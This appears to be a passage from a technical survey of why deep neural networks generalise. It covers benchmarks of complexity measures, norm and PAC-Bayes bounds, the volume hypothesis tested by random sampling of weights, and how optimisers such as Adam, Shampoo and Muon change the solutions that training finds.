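Even a loose bound may identify the quantity that matters for generalisation. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested 40 complexity measures with this in mind. They used three values each for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width, which gave 3^7 = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset, Street View House Numbers (SVHN), brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 so that differences in fit would not determine the ranking.

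Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation. A pair of networks counts +1 if the one with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation error, and −1 if the order is reversed. The average is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a useless one. But a measure that detected only depth would score 0.36 over all pairs, because depth strongly affected generalisation. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged these scores over the seven settings, which lowers the score of the depth-only measure to 0.11.

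| Measure | Average over seven settings | Depth only | Width only | Optimiser only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.13 |
| l_2 distance from initialisation | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| Number of weights | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.17 | 0 |
| l_2 norm of the weights | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.19 |
| Path norm | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 0.34 |
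| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| True generalisation error plus noise of 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The spectral bound ranked most pairs of networks in the wrong order. Distance from initialisation also did badly, even when only width changed, which was the case it was supposed to explain. The networks tested were deep convolutional networks with batch normalisation, so these results do not contradict the 2018 measurements on two-layer networks, but they suggest that the 2018 findings do not extend to networks of this kind.

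The best measure in the table was worst-case sharpness, with the allowed change in each weight proportional to the weight's size. On average, it did better than the true generalisation error with a little noise added. Removing the norm from the bounds that combine sharpness with a norm made no significant difference. This weakens the 2017 conclusion that sharpness needs to be combined with a norm, although the 2017 tests included networks trained on random labels and this study did not.

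The last column, where only the optimiser changed, is the most relevant to implicit regularisation. The path norm and the l_2 norm predicted generalisation poorly there, partly because the differences were so small that even the noisy true error scored only 0.37.

### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages hide failures. If a measure is right in 99 comparisons and always wrong in the hundredth, its average error is 1%, but it is false as a general theory. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared pairs of configurations that differed only in learning rate, width, depth, training-set size or dataset. They used ten random seeds for each configuration, so every comparison covered 100 pairs of networks. They then looked at each measure's worst comparison.

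All 24 measures failed completely by this standard. For each one, there was at least one change of configuration for which it predicted the wrong direction in every pair of networks. The failures were not evenly spread:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Some bounds based on l_2 norms instead grew with the training set, mainly in shallow and narrow networks.
- Most measures failed in most comparisons of depth. One PAC-Bayes measure handled a change from three to four layers well but was wrong about a change from four to five.
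- Norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed.
- Width had so little effect that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the random variation between runs. No measure was reliable even on these.

The worst case is a severe test, because one bad comparison among thousands is enough for a measure to fail. But the average results also depend on which networks researchers include. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance when depth varied, although several had done well in Jiang and colleagues' earlier study. Most of the networks in that study used dropout, whereas those in the later one did not. Both studies found that the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures of flatness do fairly well on average, and that spectral norms do badly.

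### Does the measure change when the network's accuracy does not?

The path norm has a good average score, but small changes in training settings can change it by several orders of magnitude. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer residual network on Fashion-MNIST with slightly different settings, which hardly changed the test error. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought it back to between 100,000 and a million.

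The optimiser affects which solution training finds, so one could argue that a measure should respond to it. Zhang and Louis accept this when the predictions also change, but they object to measures that vary by orders of magnitude while accuracy stays nearly the same. The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted all the training data, rising with Adam and falling with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01.

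Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that earlier tests lost information by combining sharpness and a norm into one number. They kept the two separate and considered only pairs of networks in which one network was lower on both. A pair is a contradiction if that network generalises worse. They combined four definitions of sharpness with four of complexity. One of the complexity measures, the function norm, is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average output.

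| Complexity measure, paired with sharpness | Contradictions, four architectures pooled | Contradictions, optimisers pooled as well |
|---|---|---|
| Function norm | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| l_2 norm of the weights | 29.9% | 27.0% |
| Path norm | 36.8% | 25.8% |
| Product of spectral norms | 28.2% | 19.6% |

Sharpness in the table is measured under fairly large random changes to the weights, with a standard deviation of half each weight's size. Measuring it by curvature at the solution often worked much worse. For an 18-layer residual network without batch normalisation, with the l_2 norm as the complexity measure, using the random changes instead of curvature cut the contradictions from 49.5% to 3.4%. But for a wide residual network without batch normalisation, even the function norm produced contradictions in about 31% of the pairs, and no other combination worked well.

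The function norm may have succeeded partly because Cheng and colleagues define generalisation as test loss minus training loss. A network with larger outputs can have a larger gap in loss than another that misclassifies the same images. Jiang and colleagues used the gap in classification error, which does not have this problem.

### Numerical values for modern networks

Until 2023, path-norm bounds did not cover networks with all the usual components, such as skip connections and pooling. In *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) extended the bounds to these networks, with a factor that grows only as the square root of depth. They evaluated the bound for residual networks trained on 1.27 million ImageNet photographs. For the 18-layer network, the bound is informative only if the l_1 path norm is at most about 10, but the actual norm was 1.3 × 10^30.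 For the deeper networks, the norm was too large for the computer's standard number format.

The l_2 path norm of the 18-layer network was only about 250, but the 2015 results rule out a width-free bound based on this norm beyond depth two. Repeatedly removing small weights and retraining reduced the l_1 path norm to about 10^17, and for the first 11 of 19 rounds the smaller networks were more accurate than the original. Low test error therefore does not require an l_1 path norm of 10^30, although 10^17 is still far too large for a useful bound. The bound is loose partly because it treats all paths as active at once, while a real input activates only some of them.

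PAC-Bayes bounds are much smaller to begin with, but rescaling the weights can increase them. Take a hidden unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and add noise of standard deviation 1 to each. If the reference distribution has the same noise and is centred at zero, the KL term is 1. Multiplying the noisy incoming weight by 10 and dividing the noisy outgoing one by 10 raises the KL term to about 99, although the noisy network still computes the same functions with the same probabilities.

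Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, proved that the bound holds with the smallest KL term over all such rescalings, and gave an algorithm that finds it. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using this smallest term typically cut the KL term to a quarter and the bound to about half, bringing some bounds from above 1 to below 1. Replacing the weights with path values and signs would give a KL term at least as small, but nobody knows how to compute it in general.

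A tight bound does not necessarily explain why a network generalises. The methods that give the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds compress a network before bounding its error. Zhang and Louis examined one such method, by Lotfi and colleagues (2022), and found that most of the bound came from the compressed network's many errors on the training data. The KL term, which should measure complexity, hardly changed with the number of training examples on either MNIST or CIFAR-10.

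Zhang and Louis obtained better results with a bound that Louis had developed earlier with Valle-Pérez. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. On two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound was close to the actual error, ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty and tracked the fall in error as the training set grew. But it depends only on the architecture, the distribution of the random weights and the data, so it cannot capture any effect of the optimiser.

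## Can networks generalise without gradient descent? The volume hypothesis

Zhang and Louis's bound treats a trained network as if it were a random network that happens to fit the training data. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed that this is close to the truth and called the idea the volume hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) define it as the claim that, among the weight settings with zero training error, those with low test error occupy a large volume.

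If good solutions occupy most of the volume, an algorithm with no bias towards particular solutions would usually find one. Generalisation would then come mainly from the architecture, contrary to the 2014 assertion that most global minima overfit badly. The hypothesis allows for bad minima as long as they are rare. Chiang and colleagues found weights for their own network that fitted every training image but misclassified all 10,000 test images.

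### Guess and Check

To test the hypothesis, Chiang and colleagues used an optimiser without preferences, called Guess and Check:

1. Draw all the weights at random from a fixed distribution, the prior.
2. If the network classifies every training example correctly, stop.
3. Otherwise, discard the weights and draw again.

Guess and Check rejects weights that don't fit the data but doesn't adjust any, so any two settings that fit keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior. It therefore samples from the prior conditioned on fitting the data, called the posterior. If the prior is uniform over a box, the chance of ending in any region is proportional to the volume of fitting weights in it. The average test error of Guess and Check thus directly measures how well a typical minimum generalises.

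If w1 and w2 are guessed independently from a standard Gaussian prior, about one guess in 340 gives an output w1 + 2·w2 within 0.1 of 5. The accepted weights lie near (1, 2) + s·(2, −1), where s is random and averages zero. On the new input (1, 0), their output averages 1. Its standard deviation is 0.89, compared with a standard deviation of 1 under the prior, so one example narrows the prediction only slightly.

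If gradient descent starts from weights drawn from the same prior, it produces the same distribution of solutions as guessing does, because it never changes the component of the weights along (2, −1). In this linear problem, gradient descent improves on guessing from that prior only if it starts closer to zero.

### How many examples a random fit needs

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel, Srebro and colleagues (2024) gave a theoretical reason why randomly drawn networks that fit the training data might generalise. They assume that some network, the teacher, labels every input correctly. Let p be the probability that a network with random weights gives the same labels as the teacher.

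1. Imagine drawing the whole sequence of guesses before seeing the training data. Guess and Check returns the first one that fits.
2. A guess equivalent to the teacher always fits, so the search takes at most 1/p guesses on average. In effect, the method chooses among roughly 1/p candidates fixed in advance.
3. A candidate with an expected error above ε fits N independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN).
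4. The probability that any of the 1/p candidates is this bad and still fits is therefore at most about (1/p)·e^(−εN). This becomes small once N is somewhat larger than ln(1/p)/ε.

The full proof also has to deal with the random length of the search. It shows that the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

N > ( ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ) ) / ε

If p is 2^(−1000), Guess and Check would need about 10^301 guesses, so nobody could run it. But it needs only about 7,100 examples to reach an error below 10% with 99% confidence. With 10,000 examples, the same theory implies that, for almost every training set, only about one in 10^22 of the networks that fit it has an error above 10%.

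The argument is useful only if p is much larger than one divided by the number of possible weight settings. Buzaglo and colleagues show that it can be, because many weight settings make a large network compute the same function as a small one. Suppose each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and the network has one hidden layer and no offsets. It matches a smaller teacher if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of the rest can then take any of the Q values.

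Suppose a student network with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units imitates a teacher with 10 hidden units. This fixes 1,000 of the student's incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing weights, leaving the other 99,000 free. If each weight can take Q = 4 values, ln(1/p) is at most 2,000·ln 4 ≈ 2,770, while the logarithm of the number of weight settings is about 140,000. An error below 10% therefore requires about 28,000 examples instead of 1.4 million.

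In deeper networks, many more weights are fixed, because every weight from a surplus unit to a copied unit in the next layer must also be zero. Buzaglo and colleagues avoid most of these constraints by giving each unit a scaling factor, as batch normalisation does, so that setting one factor to zero switches off a whole unit. The bound on the number of examples needed then grows with the number of weights in the teacher plus twice the number of units in the large network. Because this bound still rises with width, though only slightly, it does not explain why wider networks generalise better.

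The result also assumes that a small teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small it would have to be for their bound to match the performance of networks trained on ImageNet. For an 18-layer residual network with a test error of about 30%, the teacher could have an eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 weights of two bits each. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists. Failing to train one would not show that none exists, because small networks are much harder to train.

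Real-valued weights complicate the argument, since an exact copy of the teacher has probability zero. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) count networks whose weights are close enough to a copy's to compute nearly the same function. For a teacher of width w and depth d inside a network of width W and depth D, a random network that fits n examples has error at most of order w·d·W·D/n, up to logarithmic factors.

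They also allow an adversary to change some of the labels. The random network must fit the wrong labels, but it can still agree with the true function on most new inputs. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong and depth grows suitably with the data, the error bound is of order W·ε, where W is the width. With a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. It is too weak to explain how the 2014 networks fitted 5% wrong labels without significant overfitting.

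### Experiments with at most 32 images

Chiang and colleagues ran Guess and Check on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images after training on 2 to 32 examples. Larger training sets would need too many guesses, since a random labelling matches 32 two-class labels only about once in 4.3 billion tries.

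Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the product of its layers' l_2 norms before computing the training loss. Among networks with similar losses, guessed networks did about as well on test images as those trained with SGD. Wider networks did better under Guess and Check too. For larger training sets, they replaced guessing with searches that use no gradients, such as changing one weight at a time. The networks found this way also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but the searches do not sample by volume, so Chiang and colleagues did not count these results as direct support for the hypothesis.

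Grouping the networks by loss greatly affects the comparison. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better in a comparison of all the networks, because most guessed networks have higher losses. But if SGD reaches low-loss solutions that random sampling rarely finds, that is a bias of the algorithm, and comparing only networks with equal losses does not measure it.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, raised two further objections, one of which concerns initialisation. Initial weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large, so the network's scores are also large. Once SGD has fitted the training images, the loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish, so some images stay very near the decision boundary. Guess and Check does not have this problem, because rescaling a layer in a ReLU network without offsets does not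 change the network's classifications.

Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 with Guess and Check on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large initial weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard initialisation, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while Guess and Check's hardly changed. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all the images, and in almost every case the further training raised test accuracy.

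Peleg and Hein also object that the l_2 normalisation distorts comparisons between widths, because a layer's l_2 norm can grow with its width even if the layer doesn't stretch its input any more. They instead normalised by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the image. Among guessed networks with equal losses, wider ones did better under the original normalisation and worse under the new one. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

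Peleg and Hein found that, by that measure, SGD improved with width in LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks, with at most 32 training images. Random sampling with Guess and Check performed about the same at every width, apart from a slight gain for LeNet on CIFAR-10. The probability that a guess fitted the data also stayed about the same. This is the most direct evidence that the optimiser causes the benefit of width observed in 2014. If the architecture alone were responsible, random fits should have improved as well.

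Adding layers, by contrast, made Guess and Check worse, while SGD got worse or stayed level. Peleg and Hein attribute this decline to the architecture, since it appears even without gradient descent. They do not conclude that depth is harmful in general, because deeper networks often do better with more data.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation allows exact results in the limits of large width and depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that generalisation under Guess and Check falls to chance level as the factorisation becomes wider and improves as it becomes deeper.

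A 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, x) illustrates the effect of width. If the factorisation has one hidden unit, the matrix has rank 1, so the three known entries determine that x is 4. With k hidden units, every entry is a sum of k random products. As k grows, the entries become Gaussian and independent, so fitting the known entries does not help to predict x. Alexander and colleagues show that the remaining advantage over chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

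Gradient descent, by contrast, recovers a low-rank matrix at any width under the conditions of Li, Ma and Zhang's theorem. So in wide factorisations the algorithm is essential for generalisation, and the typical solution does overfit as badly as the 2014 paper claimed.

Depth helps because a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1. For 2 × 2 matrices with independent Gaussian entries, the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller typically doubles with each factor, so after ten factors it is about 1,000. Most products that fit the three known entries then have the missing entry x near 4. By the theorem, Guess and Check fails at depth d with probability at most of order 1/d.

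A preference for low rank helps only if the data have low rank, so this result need not contradict Peleg and Hein, who found that depth made random fits worse. Their deeper ReLU networks were less likely to fit the images by chance, which suggests that the functions these networks tended to compute were less suited to the images.

Even for linear classifiers, whether a typical fit generalises depends on the data. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) study two overlapping Gaussian classes in many dimensions. They prove that, when there are few enough examples per dimension, all but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers that fit the data have almost the same test error. That error can be close to chance. When there are ten times as many dimensions as examples and the best possible classifier is wrong 16% of the time, their equations give an error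 of about 47% for a typical fit. In their numerical comparisons, gradient descent on the logistic loss outperformed typical fits over a wide range of settings. But typical fits become good if the classes move further apart as the dimension grows.

### Counting networks by accuracy

Rejection sampling cannot go much beyond 32 images. With ten classes, random labels match even 30 training labels with a probability of only 10^(−30). Statistical physicists face a similar problem when they count the states of a system at each energy, and the Wang-Landau algorithm is one of their solutions.

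Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a count. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm walks through the weight settings so as to spend equal time at every pair (A, Q), however rare:

1. Start with the estimate g = 1 for every pair and an update factor f = e.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new training and test accuracies.
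3. Accept the change with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by f and record the visit.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f by √f, clear the record of visits and continue. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

If one pair contains a million times as many settings as another, the walk accepts only one in a million proposed moves from the rarer pair to the more common one. This offsets the more common pair's larger number of settings. These numbers are unknown at the start, so the walk uses estimates. Each visit to a pair raises its estimate and makes the walk less likely to return. The visits even out only when the estimates are in the right proportions.

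Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel, each over a limited range of accuracies, and let them exchange networks where the ranges overlapped. Among networks that fit the training data perfectly, the counts fall steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy, so Guess and Check would almost always produce a network with that accuracy.

The base model had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. For comparison, Pakman and colleagues trained the same binary networks with a gradient method that used the whole training set at each step. The last column gives the error rate of a typical random fit divided by that of gradient descent.

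| Dataset | Training images | Typical random fit, accuracy | Gradient descent, accuracy | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

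The gap narrowed as the training set grew. It was also smaller at 600 images than at 30 for both a deeper model and a wider one, although it widened again between 300 and 600 for the deeper model on MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture contributes more to generalisation as data accumulate.

The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because two accuracies that both approach 100% must come closer together. On MNIST, a typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. The accuracy gap and the error ratio both shrank only on Fashion-MNIST.

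Pakman and colleagues wanted to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues applied Wang-Landau sampling and simulation methods from molecular physics to four learning tasks. Among networks with the same training loss, they found that typical ones generally matched or outperformed those trained with SGD. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had also found that typical fits had high test accuracy, which increased with depth, in a small network that learned to separate points on spirals.

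The amount of data may not be the only reason for the disagreement. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 362 weights for 250 training images, or 1.4 per image, while Pakman and colleagues' base model had 127 per image even with the largest training set. A network with so few spare weights has fewer solutions for an optimiser to find. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the advantage of typical networks faded at a width of 1,000. Like Chiang and colleagues, they also compared networks at equal loss, so the comparison excludes any benefit SGD gains by reaching lower losses.

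### Do most minima overfit?

In the image classifiers sampled so far, the typical minimum does not overfit as badly as the 2014 argument assumed. Randomly sampled networks that fit 16 training images of two digits classified 82.8% of new images correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Those that fit 600 MNIST images classified 75% correctly, compared with 10% by chance and 88.5% for networks trained by gradient descent.

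However, gradient descent still did clearly better in both cases. The argument for implicit regularisation can therefore still hold with the weaker premise that typical minima generalise worse than the ones training finds. But this premise doesn't imply that the optimiser accounts for nearly all of the generalisation. Matrix factorisation and Chen and El Alaoui's linear classifiers show that the original premise can also be true, so it needs to be checked for each architecture and kind of data.

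The effect of width remains disputed. Peleg and Hein found that random fits did not improve with width, but Pakman and colleagues found that they did. With 600 MNIST images, doubling the hidden layer raised the accuracy of a typical random fit from 75.0% to 77.1%, while the accuracy of gradient descent rose only from 88.5% to 89.0%. Part of the benefit of width may therefore come from the architecture when there are more than a few dozen examples.

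Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a fundamental explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the labels of new inputs, which have no influence on the volume of weights that fit the training set. If every label outside the training set changed, the same typical solutions would generalise badly. They regard large volumes of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions. This bias explains generalisation only when combined with the fact that simple functions suit real data.

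The sampled networks and their training sets are all small. Pakman and colleagues' largest model had 151,862 binary weights, and its longest run took 645 hours for 600 images. The 2014 experiments used 50,000 MNIST images and real-valued weights. Nobody has measured the typical minimum at that scale, and the trends in the table are not enough to determine what it would be.

For larger networks, researchers can still estimate the volume around particular minima. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) describes experiments that compare an ordinary minimum with "poisoned" ones, found by training on additional examples with wrong labels. If the poisoned minima occupy much less volume, that could explain why ordinary training never reaches them. But such experiments measure volume only around minima that gradient descent has found, with or without poisoned data, so they do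 not show how many other minima of each kind exist.

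## What changing the optimiser does to trained networks

The 2014 experiments included one change of optimiser, from SGD to batch conjugate gradient, and it made almost no difference. This was a weak test because both methods are biased towards the same solution in linear regression. Later experimenters kept the architecture and data fixed and compared methods with different biases.

### Adaptive methods against SGD

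In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs, Srebro and colleagues (2017) compared SGD with AdaGrad, Adam and RMSProp, three methods that adjust each weight's step size based on its past gradients.

Starting from (0, 0) on w1 + 2·w2 = 5, the adaptive methods change both weights equally and end at (1.67, 1.67) instead of (1, 2). With several training examples, let the rows of X be the inputs and y the vector of labels. If some multiple of sign(Xᵀy) fits all the labels, the adaptive methods converge to it when started from zero.

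Wilson and colleagues used this result to construct data on which adaptive methods fail. The labels are +1 or −1, with +1 slightly more common. Each input has three kinds of feature:

- The first feature equals the label.
- The next two features are always 1.
- The remaining features are 1 for a single training example and 0 for all others. A positive example has one such feature and a negative example has five.

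Only the first feature helps on new inputs, but the adaptive methods give every feature seen in training a weight of the same size, +¼ or −¼. These weights fit the training set exactly, since the output is ¼(1 + 2 + 1) = 1 for a positive example and ¼(−1 + 2 − 5) = −1 for a negative one. On new inputs, the features specific to single training examples contribute nothing, so the output is ¾ for positive inputs and ¼ for negative ones. The classifier therefore labels everything positive, and its test error is the share of negative inputs, which can be close to one half.

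Gradient descent makes no errors on the same data. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, it gives the first feature a weight of about 0.97 and each constant feature about 0.01. The model's output is 0.99 for new positive inputs and −0.94 for new negative ones. The gradient for the first feature adds up over all 100 examples, and adaptive scaling removes this advantage. The example is deliberately extreme, and data in which rare features matter could favour the adaptive methods.

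Wilson and colleagues also trained networks on four tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, predicting the next character of *War and Peace*, and two kinds of sentence parsing. They ran each experiment from five random starts and searched for the best step size and decay schedule for every method. The adaptive methods often made faster progress early on, but SGD, with or without momentum, did better on test or validation data in all four tasks, even where an adaptive method had reached an equal or lower training loss. In those cases, slower optimisation cannot explain the adaptive method's worse results.

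However, the search left Adam's other settings at their defaults, including the stability constant ε. Since a very large ε turns Adam into gradient descent with momentum, a search that includes ε should find settings roughly as good as SGD's or better. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) found that adaptive methods never did worse than momentum once the search was broad enough. The gap found in 2017 therefore applies to particular settings of Adam, not to Adam in general.

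### Batch size and gradient noise

The variance of SGD's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. The table shows three of the networks. Sharpness is their measure of how much small changes in the weights can raise the loss, given here as a percentage with α = 0.001.

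| Network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

The CIFAR-10 comparison is the cleanest because training accuracy was 99.99% with both batch sizes. Keskar and colleagues suggested that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

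A model with one weight, w, shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss on one training example does not depend on w, and the loss on another is 1.5·w², so w = 0 fits both. With a step size of 1, full-batch gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and converges to 0. SGD on single examples either leaves w unchanged or multiplies it by 1 − 3 = −2, so it moves away from the minimum. If the second loss is 0.5·w² instead, the minimum is flatter and SGD reaches 0 the first time it draws that example.

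It is less clear that sharpness causes the loss of accuracy. Sharpness rose 167-fold on MNIST, where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, and only 33-fold on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell by 5.3 points. Keskar and colleagues narrowed the accuracy gap by modifying large-batch training, for example by adding altered copies of the images, but the minima remained relatively sharp.

*Train longer, generalize better* (2017), by Hoffer and colleagues, offered another explanation. With 50,000 training images, a batch size of 256 gives about 195 updates per pass through the data, while one of 5,000 gives 10. The paper notes that small-batch training also ended further from the initial weights. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the gap came from the small number of updates and disappeared when the experimenters adjusted that number. The survey also reports ImageNet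 training with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. This required raising the step size in proportion to the batch size, after a gradual start.

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the full training set in every step and matched SGD's accuracy after adding explicit regularisation. The noise in SGD can therefore act as a regulariser but is not necessary, which agrees with the 2014 conjugate gradient run.

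### Designing optimisers for the solutions they reach

Most new optimisers are designed to speed up training. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should also design optimisers to produce solutions with chosen properties, such as sparsity or resistance to forgetting. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which Neyshabur helped to develop, is an existing example, designed to improve generalisation rather than training speed.

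Pascanu and colleagues' first example is forgetting, where training a network on a new task often destroys what it learned from earlier ones. Gradient descent and Adam treat each weight's slope separately, while the optimiser Shampoo also accounts for how the slopes of different weights are related. They expected this to avoid unnecessary changes to the weights, so that each task would use less of the network's capacity.

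In one experiment, small networks learned three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. SGD, AdamW (Adam with a modified form of weight decay) and Shampoo started from identical weights, each with its own tuned settings. Averaged over ten runs, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best final accuracy across the three tasks, and their hidden layers had a lower effective rank. In a second test, a network saw the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. It kept high accuracy only on the last pair when trained with Adam, but still recognised some of the earlier digits when trained with Shampoo. Reducing Adam's step size did not close the gap.

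Their other example is Powerpropagation, an existing method that favours sparse networks by writing each weight as w = φ·|φ|^(a−1), with a > 1. Under gradient flow on φ, w changes at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to w, times |w|^(2−2/a). An optimiser can apply this factor directly, without changing the network. For a = 2 the factor is |w|, so the optimiser behaves like gradient flow on squared parameters and also favours sparse solutions when the initial weights are small. The equivalence is exact only for infinitely small steps.

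This example also raises an objection that Pascanu and colleagues discuss. If a change of parameterisation can have the same effect, there may be no need to put the preference into the optimiser. They reply that using the optimiser is sometimes more convenient, especially with a large pretrained model, whose architecture is already fixed. They also address the objection that systems should learn useful structure from data instead of relying on built-in preferences. They answer that every optimiser has some preference, so it is better to choose it knowingly.

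The MNIST experiments are small, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. The experiments show that an optimiser can change properties of a network other than its test accuracy on the training task, but they do not show that designers can reliably predict the change.

### Muon and the loss of simplicity

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, examined a possible downside of Muon's speed. In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, gradient descent learns the components of the data one at a time, strongest first, as in greedy low-rank learning, and slows down near a saddle point before each new component. Muon sets all the singular values of its update to about 1, so a small gradient does not slow it down.

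The theory covers a simplified version of Muon with exact singular values and no momentum. Each layer's singular values grow at rate 1, so after time t every component of the product that is still being learned has size t². If the target has singular values 3 and 1, the network finishes learning the weaker component at time 1 and the stronger one at √3 ≈ 1.73, whereas gradient descent learns the stronger one first. The network therefore never has a stage where it has learned only the strongest component. Dragutinović and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified attention layer, where gradient descent trains one attention head at a time and simplified Muon trains them all together.

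Their clearest experiment is a routing task. A linear network has seven input encoders and seven output decoders, joined by one shared layer. Each encoder represents the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and every decoder should produce the same four output vectors. Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of encoder and decoder. Both SGD and simplified Muon fitted these perfectly, but only SGD gave the right outputs for the other 35. With SGD, the shared layer had rank close to 4, the smallest that solves the task, while with simplified Muon it had a much higher effective rank.

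The proposed reason is similar to the one in Wilson and colleagues' example. Under gradient descent, a component shared by many combinations receives gradient from all of them and grows fastest. Equalising the singular values removes this advantage, so separate solutions for each combination grow just as quickly.

In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to each MNIST image, with its position indicating the label. They then tested networks on images where the digit and the pixel disagreed. A convolutional network followed the digit more often after training with SGD and the pixel more often after training with Muon. But when they made the pixel brighter during training, Muon did better than SGD at recognising digits in images without the pixel, because SGD's tendency to learn the strongest feature first helps only if that feature is useful.

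In the last task, transformers learned to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers, such as 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 for steps of +3. Training included steps of +1, −1, +2, +3 and −3, but not −2. Transformers trained with SGD handled −2 almost as well as +2, while those trained with Muon did poorly on −2.

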